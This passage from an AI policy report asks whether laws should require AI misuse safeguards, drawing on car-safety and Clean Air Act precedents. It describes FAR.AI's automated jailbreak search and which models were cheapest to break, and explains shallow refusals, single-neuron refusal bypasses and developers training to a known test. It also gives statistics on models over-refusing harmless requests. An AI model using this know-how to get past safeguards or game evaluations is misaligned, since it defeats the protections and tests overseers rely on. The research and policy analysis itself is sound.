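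NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule, which would raise the share of vehicles with the system from 71% to 100%. That calculation assumes that the share would otherwise have stayed at 71%. Mashaw and Harfst think this very unlikely, because Ford had already announced that it would fit the system to all its vehicles and a manufacturer that left it out would have risked lawsuits. They estimate from the trend that the industry would have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without the rule.

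The table compares the required share with a straight line drawn through 29% in 2006 and 71% in 2011, to estimate roughly what the rule would still have added.

| Model year | Required share | Share on trend | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 2010 | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| 2011 | 95% | 71% | 24 points |
| 2012 | 100% | 79% | 21 points |
| 2013 | 100% | 88% | 12 points |
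| 2014 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The additions sum to 74 percentage points, or about three-quarters of one year's new vehicles. If sales are steady, one year's new vehicles prevent about as many deaths over their lifetimes as the whole fleet prevents in a year. On NHTSA's estimates, the rule would then have saved roughly 3,900 to 7,100 lives in total, rather than 1,547 to 2,534 every year indefinitely.

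The true number could be lower, since NHTSA tightened the timetable after six manufacturers shared their production plans, which suggests that some were ahead of the trend. It could also be higher, since Congress had ordered a rollover rule in 2005 and manufacturers may have planned for 71% partly because they expected a requirement.

### Fewer lawsuits, but slower progress

Companies had little reason to sue over rules that required what they were already doing, and little chance of winning. Safety groups and tyre companies brought the only court challenges to the eight rules, seeking a stricter standard for tyre-pressure warnings. Mandating existing safety features also helped buyers of cheaper cars, since manufacturers tend to put new features in luxury models first.

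Still, Mashaw and Harfst call NHTSA's achievement partly illusory. They calculate that its rule on seat belts and airbags and six other rules from before 1974 accounted for about 90% of the lives saved in 2012 that it could credit to its standards. Newer technologies had not yet reached every car on the road by then, so their share should have grown since. The success of the older rules also doesn't prove that forcing new technology works better, because much of the benefit came from seat belts, a simple device that already existed.

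Earlier adoption of airbags would probably have saved lives. NHTSA's rule originally required protection that worked without any action by the passenger, but let manufacturers choose the method. They chose automatic seat belts that people could unbuckle. The Reagan administration then withdrew the rule, arguing that many people would unbuckle them. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the withdrawal, partly because the agency had not explained why it could not require airbags. Congress had blocked enforcement of the rule in the late 1970s, but about 12 years later it ordered airbags for both front seats, although the technology had changed little. By 2012, airbags had saved almost 43,000 lives.

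Public Citizen's *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* made a related complaint. The consumer group welcomed the faster timetable but thought the standard too weak. NHTSA had set the minimum at what systems already in production could do, so the rule gave manufacturers no reason to improve them.

Some economists doubt that regulators should require even very effective safety devices. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) used Texas accident records to study driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. These systems cut accidents by more than half and fatal accidents by about two-thirds. The share of car models offering them rose from roughly 10% in 2010 to 53% in 2018 without a mandate. The economists oppose a mandate because they think buyers understand the benefits and other road users would gain too little to justify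 the cost to people who don't want the systems. This argument is much weaker for AI safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks, which mainly protect people other than the customer.

### What made these rules work

A diffusion mandate helps most when laggards would otherwise catch up slowly or not at all. Carmakers were adopting stability control quickly, whereas AI developers have been slow to copy even each other's safety frameworks. But AI safeguards share only some of the features that made brakes, couplers and stability control easy to require.

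Regulators had good evidence that the devices worked. NHTSA could compare crashes in cars with and without stability control. Testers can similarly measure how often an AI safeguard stops an attack, as Gray Swan did in its November contest. They can't yet show how much real harm a safeguard prevents, because the worst harms are rare and a blocked attacker may use another model.

An inspector could also check the devices. A coupler is in plain view. Stability control depends partly on software, and NHTSA found it almost impossible to write a single driving test that only cars with stability control could pass, so it required certain components and functions as well as a test. The same approach would suit AI filters, but these run on a developer's own servers, so an inspector would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

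Railway couplers and stability control systems change little for years after installation, but AI developers change their models and filters every few months. A developer that passes an inspection in July may therefore be selling a quite different product by November. Safeguards can also get worse unintentionally, as the refusals did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested.

The physical safety devices on trains and cars were hard to remove, and few owners wanted to remove them. The automatic seat belt was an exception. Owners could detach it with its release buckle, which undermined the rule. AI safeguards are easier to remove, since a developer can switch off a filter in software, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals.

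AI safeguards also face attackers who adapt. Stability control that prevents 34% of crashes this year should prevent about the same share next year, because road conditions don't change in response to it. But once attackers find and share a jailbreak, a filter that stopped nearly everything may stop very little, so a law that named a particular filter could soon require something useless. A partial solution is to let a regulator update the requirement, as the brake rules of 1903 to 1910 did by allowing the ICC to raise the requirement without a new Act. Lawmakers could also require a result, as American pollution law does when it bases limits on what the best performers achieve, and make developers pass new attack tests whenever their models or the known attacks change.

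## How a minimum standard is drawn from leaders' practice

### The best-performer rule for toxic air pollutants

A regulator that wants to require what leaders already do must first turn their practice into a number or a list that other firms can meet. The clearest legal formula for this is in the US Clean Air Act's provisions on toxic air pollutants. Before 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wide discretion over which of these pollutants to regulate, and its limits had to protect public health with an ample margin of safety. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) report in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* that the agency set standards for only seven substances in two decades. In 1990 Congress ordered standards for more than 100 named pollutants and tied them to what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

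Under Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), EPA sorts plants into categories and sets emission limits for each. In a category with 30 or more existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%. In a smaller category, EPA uses the average of the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled plant of its kind.

The formula sets only a floor. EPA then considers whether a stricter limit is achievable, weighing cost and energy use. Existing plants get up to three years to comply, and sometimes a fourth to install equipment. EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance* explains that the aim is to bring dirtier plants to levels that cleaner ones already reach, while letting each plant find the cheapest way to do so.

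In the larger categories, EPA's average excludes plants that first met the strictest existing emission rate in the 18 to 30 months before the new standard. A leader that has just installed the best controls therefore doesn't immediately raise the floor for everyone else. A similar delay in an AI rule would give a developer time to try a new safeguard, and drop it if it worked badly, before it became compulsory.

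### What the formula would give for AI developers

The nine overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's index can illustrate how the rule works. Nine is fewer than 30, so the floor is the average of the best five:

(2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01 + 1.32 + 0.88) ÷ 5 = 1.83

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind meet this minimum standard, and the other six developers do not. The six include Meta and Z.ai, whose scores were included in the average.

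The floor depends heavily on how many developers the regulator averages and how it groups them. The best five developers are more than half of the nine, whereas five plants out of 29 would be about a sixth. If the regulator averaged only the best three, the floor would be 2.32 and only Anthropic would meet it. The Clean Air Act also lets EPA distinguish between classes, types and sizes of plant. If an AI regulator similarly put Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral in a separate category because they publish the weights of many of their models, the floor for that category would be 0.64, which Z.ai and Alibaba already meet.

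A floor that the regulator recalculated every year could also fall. The leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, as Axios reported. If the top three each lost half a point, the floor would drop from 1.83 to 1.53. Writing the number into a rule prevents such a drop until someone revises the rule.

Grades are a poor substitute for emissions measurements, though. EPA measures emissions in physical units, so a tonne of a pollutant from one plant is comparable to a tonne from another. The index averages expert judgements about very different things, so a developer could raise its score by protecting whistleblowers better without changing its filters. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Google DeepMind would comfortably exceed this floor even though Gemini 3.1 Pro is vulnerable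 to jailbreaks.

### The peer ceiling

A regulator can compare companies one practice at a time instead of judging each company as a whole. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, took this approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

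They also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies for each criterion. They multiplied the highest score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and added up the results. For example, one criterion was whether a company has a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25% and the rest scored zero, so the calculation used 75% for that criterion.

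The peer ceiling, the score a company could reach by copying the best practices of the others, was 54%, three times the median score of 18%. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, so even Anthropic was 20 points below the ceiling. The gap was largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
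| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the best governance practices at AI companies are strong because companies can borrow from older industries, which have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Companies have less to copy when they analyse the risks of advanced AI, because methods for doing so are still being developed.

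A law that required the whole peer ceiling would put all 12 companies in breach, including the leaders. Each practice has already been promised by at least one company, but nobody has shown that a single company can run them all together or what that would cost. The best-five average is too lenient in one respect, because it requires nothing of a company that does well overall but lacks one important safeguard.

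The ceiling is 46 points below the benchmark, so all the companies would still fall short even if they copied their peers perfectly. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their plans for preventing a loss of control over AI systems mostly described research still to be done. A diffusion mandate can't fill these gaps because there is no good practice for other companies to adopt.

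Under US law, within eight years of setting an air pollution standard based on the best performers, EPA must consider whether the remaining risk calls for a stricter one to protect public health. An AI law could likewise require a later check on whether the leaders' own safeguards are good enough.

The peer ceiling measures what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not the quality of the practice behind it, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective.

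### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI tested the safeguards themselves and, in July 2026, published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a shared minimum built entirely from defences that developers already use in production. To meet it, a model must resist a set of common jailbreaks well enough that no known or easily discovered version of them works reliably. The standard covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

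*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested models against this standard. The testers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, which could be combined in more than 100 million ways. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

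Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the testers used three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least half. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 different requests and applied the same threshold. Finally, they ran the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests and counted any that succeeded on at least three-quarters as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

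| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search had already found the same weak points, and expertise mainly made the attacks more effective. The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

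An automated system classified each attack as a success or a failure. FAR.AI's staff checked it by labelling 600 responses themselves. The system wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

These tests have other limits:

- They leave out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more but can be especially effective against the strongest models.
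- The testers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would really have helped someone.
- Specialists disagreed more about the chemistry and explosives questions than the others, because some of the same information has legitimate uses.
- All the requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass.

The last limit matters most if a government turns the standard into law, since a lagging developer could comply by making its model much less useful. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers also report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each major version of a service, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

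Even so, FAR.AI's results are closer than the index's grades to an emissions reading, because they come from the same attacks on each model. They show that at least two developers can withstand attacks that defeat two others. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts before, or instead of, imposing it on everyone.

### Naming a safeguard, setting a result or requiring a process

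FAR.AI's standard lists attacks that a model should resist. FAR.AI separately recommends meeting the standard by combining filters, monitors and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. A government could base a law on either the standard or the recommendations.

A technique rule specifies the safeguard, for example by requiring a filter on every answer about biology. An inspector can easily check whether a filter exists, and a small developer knows what to build. But a developer can comply with a cheap filter that catches very little, and a developer that uses a better method gets no credit if the rule doesn't include it.

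A performance rule sets a result instead, such as no universal jailbreaks in a given test. Under US air pollution law, the EPA must take this approach by setting a numerical emissions limit wherever that is feasible. It may require particular equipment or working practices only where a limit is not feasible, for instance because measuring the emissions is impracticable. Even then, a plant may use a different method if it can show that the method reduces emissions by at least as much.

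A performance rule is only as good as its test. Suppose one attack combination in 2,000 works on a model. A test of 1,000 random combinations would miss every working one about 60% of the time, so the same model could pass one week and fail the next. Developers may also train their models to resist the attacks in the test without making them much safer against others. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, and a regulator would probably have to do the same.

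A numerical limit might use rates like those in Gray Swan's benchmarks, which estimate the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rate for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Only Astra would meet a limit of 2%, but both would meet a limit of 6%. A regulator could set the limit by applying the best-performer formula to these rates. The benchmark covers 54 models, enough for the 12% rule, but closely related models from one company could fill the top places, so the regulator would have to count developers instead of models.

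A process rule requires a developer to follow certain steps, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release and recording who approved the result. It suits risks that nobody yet knows how to measure or prevent, including some on which all 12 frameworks scored badly. It is also the easiest kind of rule to satisfy on paper. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies describe important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

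Lawmakers can combine these approaches, as NHTSA did for stability control. For AI misuse, a performance rule could cover the finished product. A few technique rules could cover layers of safeguards that a test of the product can't check, such as the refusals missing from the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Process rules could cover the remaining risks until there are better ways to measure them.

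### The danger of freezing a technique

The usual objection to technique rules is that they lock in whatever was best when lawmakers wrote them. A developer that has to pay for an outdated filter also has less money and less reason to build something better. Performance rules can become outdated too, because a test made of last year's attacks may be a poor measure of protection against this year's.

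The usual way to keep a standard current is to schedule revisions. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its toxic pollutant standards at least every eight years and revise them as necessary to account for new practices and technology. Eight years is far too long for AI. FAR.AI had to test new flagship models from three of the four companies it covered within two weeks of testing their predecessors, and it plans to keep updating its rankings and its standard. A yearly review, with an earlier one whenever someone finds a serious new type of attack, would be more realistic.

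For the scheduled review to work, the regulator needs current evidence, so it must be able to demand test results and cost data from developers, as EPA can demand data on emissions and controls. It also needs the power to change the requirements without a new law, as the ICC had for railway brakes. And it must be able to remove safeguards from the requirements as well as add them, or developers will have to maintain ones that no longer do anything.

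The regulator must also meet its deadlines. An agency that can choose its own pace may do little, as EPA did when it issued only seven standards in two decades. Congress responded in 1990 by setting deadlines that ranged from two to ten years. If EPA missed the deadline for a category by 18 months, large plants in that category had to apply for individual permits with limits equivalent to the missing standard. An AI law could similarly require each developer to show that its safeguards match current good practice whenever the official standard is out of date.

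Frequent revision burdens developers, who need time to build and test safeguards. A standard that changes every few months may leave a small company permanently behind. The regulator could reduce this burden by keeping the required result stable while updating the attacks used to test for it, and by giving developers a short, fixed period to deal with new attacks. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's report, requirements should also rise with a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Developers could then see in advance what a more capable model would need.

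### Five tests of maturity

Before a law requires a safeguard, lawmakers need to know whether it is ready. A mature safeguard passes five tests:

1. Someone other than its developer has measured its effect. A company's own figures may reflect an easy test, and its reputation depends on the result.
2. At least two developers use it in production. The peer ceiling counts a practice that only one company has adopted, but that company may have unusual resources or a system that suits the safeguard particularly well.
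3. Its cost is known, including how many harmless requests it blocks. A safeguard that leaders can afford may be too expensive for a smaller developer, and one that refuses many ordinary medical questions will make enemies quickly.
4. An outsider can check that it is running and that it works. Otherwise, the law mostly burdens the companies that obey it honestly.
5. It transfers to other developers. It has to work on models other than the one it was built for, and the laggards have to be able to get the knowledge they need to build it.

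The three-point seat belt would have passed all five once several carmakers had adopted it. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, recalls that Volvo introduced the belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the design, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. He argues that AI has no equivalent yet because there is still too much we don't know about making models safe. He mentions, for example, that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable, so ordinary progress can look like better safety.

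Arbel therefore wants governments to start with rewards. He proposes tax credits for safety research, cheaper access to certified AI services, preference in government contracts and public honours for important safety work. If these rewards produce better safeguards and tests, lawmakers will have more to require later. He also thinks rewards stand a better chance than mandates in the current US political climate.

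FAR.AI's conclusion that every weakness it found already has a defence seems to conflict with Arbel's argument, but the two positions are partly compatible. A seat belt is a single cheap device that works in almost any car, whereas the strongest AI safeguards consist of several layers that developers have to keep updating. That makes them harder to write into law, but it doesn't justify exempting lagging developers. Arbel's argument is much stronger for loss of control over AI systems, where Stelling and colleagues found mostly research plans.

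### Getting the knowledge to laggards

Volvo made the fifth test easy to meet by sharing its design. AI developers share some of their safeguard designs by publishing descriptions and releasing open filters such as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard.

A published description is often not enough to reproduce a working safeguard. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A lagging developer that reads the papers still lacks much of what the leaders learned in that time, such as which examples to train a filter on and where to set its threshold. Companies may keep these details as trade secrets to stay ahead of rivals and to avoid helping attackers.

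Congress faced a version of this problem with pollution standards in 1970. If a standard depended on a patented device, the patent owner could refuse to let competitors use it, leaving them unable to comply. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act therefore allows compulsory licences, which require a patent owner to let someone else use an invention in return for payment. EPA applies to the Attorney General, who can take the matter to a federal court, and the court sets reasonable terms.

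The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994) sets strict conditions. EPA must find that a company needs the patent to comply, has tried to obtain a licence and has no reasonable alternative. It must also find that the lack of a licence may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. Each application can cover only one patent, and the company may use the invention only in the United States and only as far as compliance requires.

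EPA had never used its compulsory licensing power by 1993, according to *Compulsory Patent Licenses and Environmental Protection* (1993), an article in the *Tulane Environmental Law Journal*. In 1992 the agency treated a control for dry-cleaning machines as unachievable because someone held a patent on it, although a compulsory licence might have solved the problem. The power may still have had a small effect on inventors. In a 1982 survey by the American Bar Association, about 16% of the companies that knew about the power said they considered it when deciding whether to invest in an idea, but it didn't affect their decisions about granting licences.

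Compulsory patent licences would probably help AI laggards even less, because most of what they lack is unpatented know-how. The 1970 Senate bill also covered trade secrets and know-how. A statement in the Congressional Record (1970) argued that making every industry disclose everything it knew would be unworkable, and senators narrowed the provision to knowledge in commercial use. The final law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), covers only patents. Section 112 also protects trade secrets from being compromised by the measures EPA's standards call for.

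An AI law could revive the broader idea, but know-how is hard to transfer by court order. Much of the skill in running a filter, unlike a patented invention, is not written down, and a judge would struggle to tell whether a reluctant company had shared everything useful. Arbel suggests compulsory licences at modest royalties for safety patents, which would at least pay the inventor. A regulator could also arrange for developers to share attack data and test results confidentially. FAR.AI already does this on a small scale by giving the full version of its report to governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it.

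The evidence that safeguards can transfer is encouraging but incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI each built layered defences that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, so the result isn't specific to one company's model. SpaceXAI also made progress in biology, where the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the combinations worked about as often or more often on Grok 4.5.

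## Refusal training: how it works and whether it is ready to be required

Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some harmful requests, so a law requiring refusal training would change little for most of them. Developers differ in how well the training works, especially on harder requests and under attack.

### From a written policy to a trained model

The developer first writes a policy on what the model may and may not help with. People or other models then write example requests with the answers the policy calls for, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

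The developer next trains the model on preferences. It collects pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and adjusts the model to make the better kind more likely. In a common version, the developer uses people's comparisons to train a second model to score answers, then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training step that OpenAI added for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant policy and tells it to consult the policy before answering. Another model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the request, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

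These models still learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what a request suggested about the user's intent. The o3 model fully answered one technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore rewarded "safe completions", which help the user as far as the policy allows. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplies the two scores. With invented numbers, the rewards might look like this:

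- A detailed and dangerous answer earns 0.9 × 0 = 0.
- A bare refusal earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- A general explanation without the dangerous details earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biological requests, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. When OpenAI changed only the safety training, safety on biological requests stayed about the same and the answers became more helpful.

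### How developers compare

Developers' models differ little in how safely they respond to blunt harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes a set of 100 such requests about severe harms, including violence and self-harm. In Stanford results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025, six models scored 0.92 to 1.00 on this set, where 1 is the safest score. The same six scored 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench, a harder set of 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime and biological harm.

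Most of the weak HarmBench scores had improved by the end of May 2026, when the Future of Life Institute collected results for its latest index. The table also shows scores on AIR-Bench, which measures refusals of requests that break government rules or company policies, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Developer | HarmBench, Nov. 2025 | HarmBench, May 2026 | AIR-Bench, May 2026 | XSTest, May 2026 |
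|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Anthropic | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Z.ai | – | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | – | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Meta | 0.66 | – | – | – |

A good score here is weak evidence that a model can resist jailbreaks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* notes that these results come from giving the model each request directly, whereas the original benchmark uses 16 attack methods. Grok 4.3, the xAI model in the May column, scored 0.91, yet FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for it in biology alone. Scores may also be too close together to show real differences between models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most models released in 2024 and 2025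 average between 0.90 and 0.98 on the Stanford safety suite.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with direct requests and with 30 known jailbreak methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL each responded safely to 92% of requests in a direct test of refusals. Under jailbreak attacks, 54% of GPT-5.2's responses were safe, compared with 33% of Qwen3-VL's. No model withstood all 30 methods on more than 6% of the harmful requests.

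Another gap appears on expert questions. Lower scores are better on the index's test of hazardous virology questions, so the scores appear to be the share of questions a model did not refuse. Anthropic's model scored 42%, xAI's 44% and OpenAI's 84%. Models from the other five developers with results all scored above 98%.

### Why refusals are shallow

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2024 Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, where an answer starts either to refuse or to help. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the need for each token to fit the ones before it. Once a reply has opened with an apology, a refusal follows almost automatically, so training does little to change the later tokens. The weakness is that a reply that starts by helping with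 a harmful request will probably continue to help.

Refusals also depend on small parts of a model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single "refusal direction" by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews later work that traces refusals to specific components. One study traced the safety training of Llama models to 50 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Another found that a single neuron could be enough to get past a model's refusals.

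Reasoning before answering may help models decide what to refuse less than one would expect. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models. Using a model's activations at the first token of reasoning, they could predict whether it would refuse with 76% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on made some models refuse more and others less, but none improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Deciding early can be reasonable, since many requests are clearly harmful or harmless. The largest closed models may also behave differently.

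Some newer methods affect more than the first few tokens of a model's output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment.

Shallowness also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals, even when nobody intends it to. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training two models on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their refusals. *DataShield* (2026) examined what such harmless training changes inside a Llama model. The model could still recognise harmful requests, since its activations clearly separated them from harmless ones, but it complied with the harmful ones more often.

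A company that adapts a model for maths lessons could weaken its refusals without noticing. If a rule required testing only the original model, the change would go undetected. RefusalGuard's training method preserves refusals much better, but the company has to choose to use it.

### The cost of refusing too much

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models in three ways and measured both resistance to jailbreaks and over-refusal. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

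| Training method | Jailbreak prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitating example answers | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitating answers with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Learning from preferences | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Preference training stopped nearly all the jailbreak prompts but made the model refuse almost a third of the harmless prompts, which the researchers had chosen because they sound dangerous. Training with reasoning avoided this problem on Gemma but not on the other two models, which refused 24% and 43% of the harmless prompts.

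A model that refuses more often is not reliably safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers. Some developers evidently train their models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones much better than others do.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse biology requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, which ranged from work on ordinary human proteins to work on toxins and dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the riskier prompts while answering the benign ones, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessors and no better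 at refusing the risky prompts. A single refusal can halt an automated research process that depends on the model.

### A rule with two thresholds

A regulator can discourage both kinds of failure by setting two limits, and China already has numerical thresholds for refusals. Suppose a model has to handle at least 99% of harmful requests safely and may refuse at most 5% of harmless ones. A safe partial answer counts towards the first threshold, since a rule that counted only refusals would penalise safe completions. Applied to five of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rule gives these results:

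| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.84% | 0.80% | Passes |
| Falcon 3 7B | 100% | 9.47% | Refuses too much |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.70% | 11.12% | Refuses too much |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 70.29% | 0.26% | Gives too many harmful answers |
| Airavata 7B | 88.30% | 40.70% | Fails both |

A developer could pass such a rule by training to the test. Imagine a model that handles 70% of harmful requests safely, and a regulator that reuses the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests every year. The developer learns what they are and trains the model on them and on close variants. The model now handles 99.5% of the harmful test requests safely and refuses 1% of the harmless ones, so it passes easily. But if the test resembles only 5% of the harmful requests that real users send, and the model treats the rest as before,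 its true rate is:

(0.05 × 99.5%) + (0.95 × 70%) = 71.5%

Training can be this narrow. In experiments on political requests, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used paired examples to teach two models where to stop refusing. Wrongful refusals close to that line fell by 48 and 53 percentage points, while the models' general harmfulness and XSTest scores hardly changed. This training was meant to reduce over-refusal, but a developer could use equally narrow training to improve its results on a known test.

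The regulator can make this harder by keeping its requests secret, as Gray Swan does, and drawing new ones for each test. It should also set a separate threshold for each type of harm, because an average can hide a weak area. Across the models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), about 95% of responses to requests about violent crimes declined to help, compared with only 47% of responses to requests for specialised advice. The regulator also needs to take care over how answers are judged. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges largely agreed about over-refusal but often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so whether a developer close to the 99% line passes might depend on the judge.

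### Is refusal training ready to be required?

Refusal training passes most of the five tests of maturity. Several outside groups have measured its effect on direct requests, and all the developers in the index appear to use it. It also transfers well. Nguyen and colleagues, a team of three at an Australian university, trained refusals into models from Meta, Google and Alibaba with at most 20,000 examples from public datasets. The main drawback is over-refusal. A regulator can measure and limit it, but keeping it low takes skill that weaker developers may lack.

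Checking refusal training is harder. Anyone can send test requests to a public model, but a refusal may come from a filter rather than from training. Weidener and colleagues think that Anthropic's high refusal rate in biology is due more to the service they used to access the models than to the models' weights. To test the training alone, an inspector needs a version of the model without filters, like those OpenAI gave SecureBio.

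Lawmakers could therefore require refusal training now, with both thresholds and a separate test without filters, but it would do little against determined attackers. If a minimum HarmBench score of 0.90 had been required in May 2026, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral would have failed. xAI would have passed, yet its next model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's July tests. For weapons and cyberattacks, where one successful attack can do great damage, developers also need safeguards that still work after a refusal fails.

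## Filters and monitors: how they work and whether they are ready to be required

When a model fails to refuse a dangerous request, filters and monitors can still stop the answer or alert the developer's staff.

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it produces | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's message | An estimate of how likely the message is to be harmful | Software blocks the message |
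| Output filter | The answer, while the model writes it | An estimate that changes with each new token | Software cuts the answer off |
| Internal-signal monitor (probe) | The model's activations | A score | Software blocks the answer or has a stronger filter check it |
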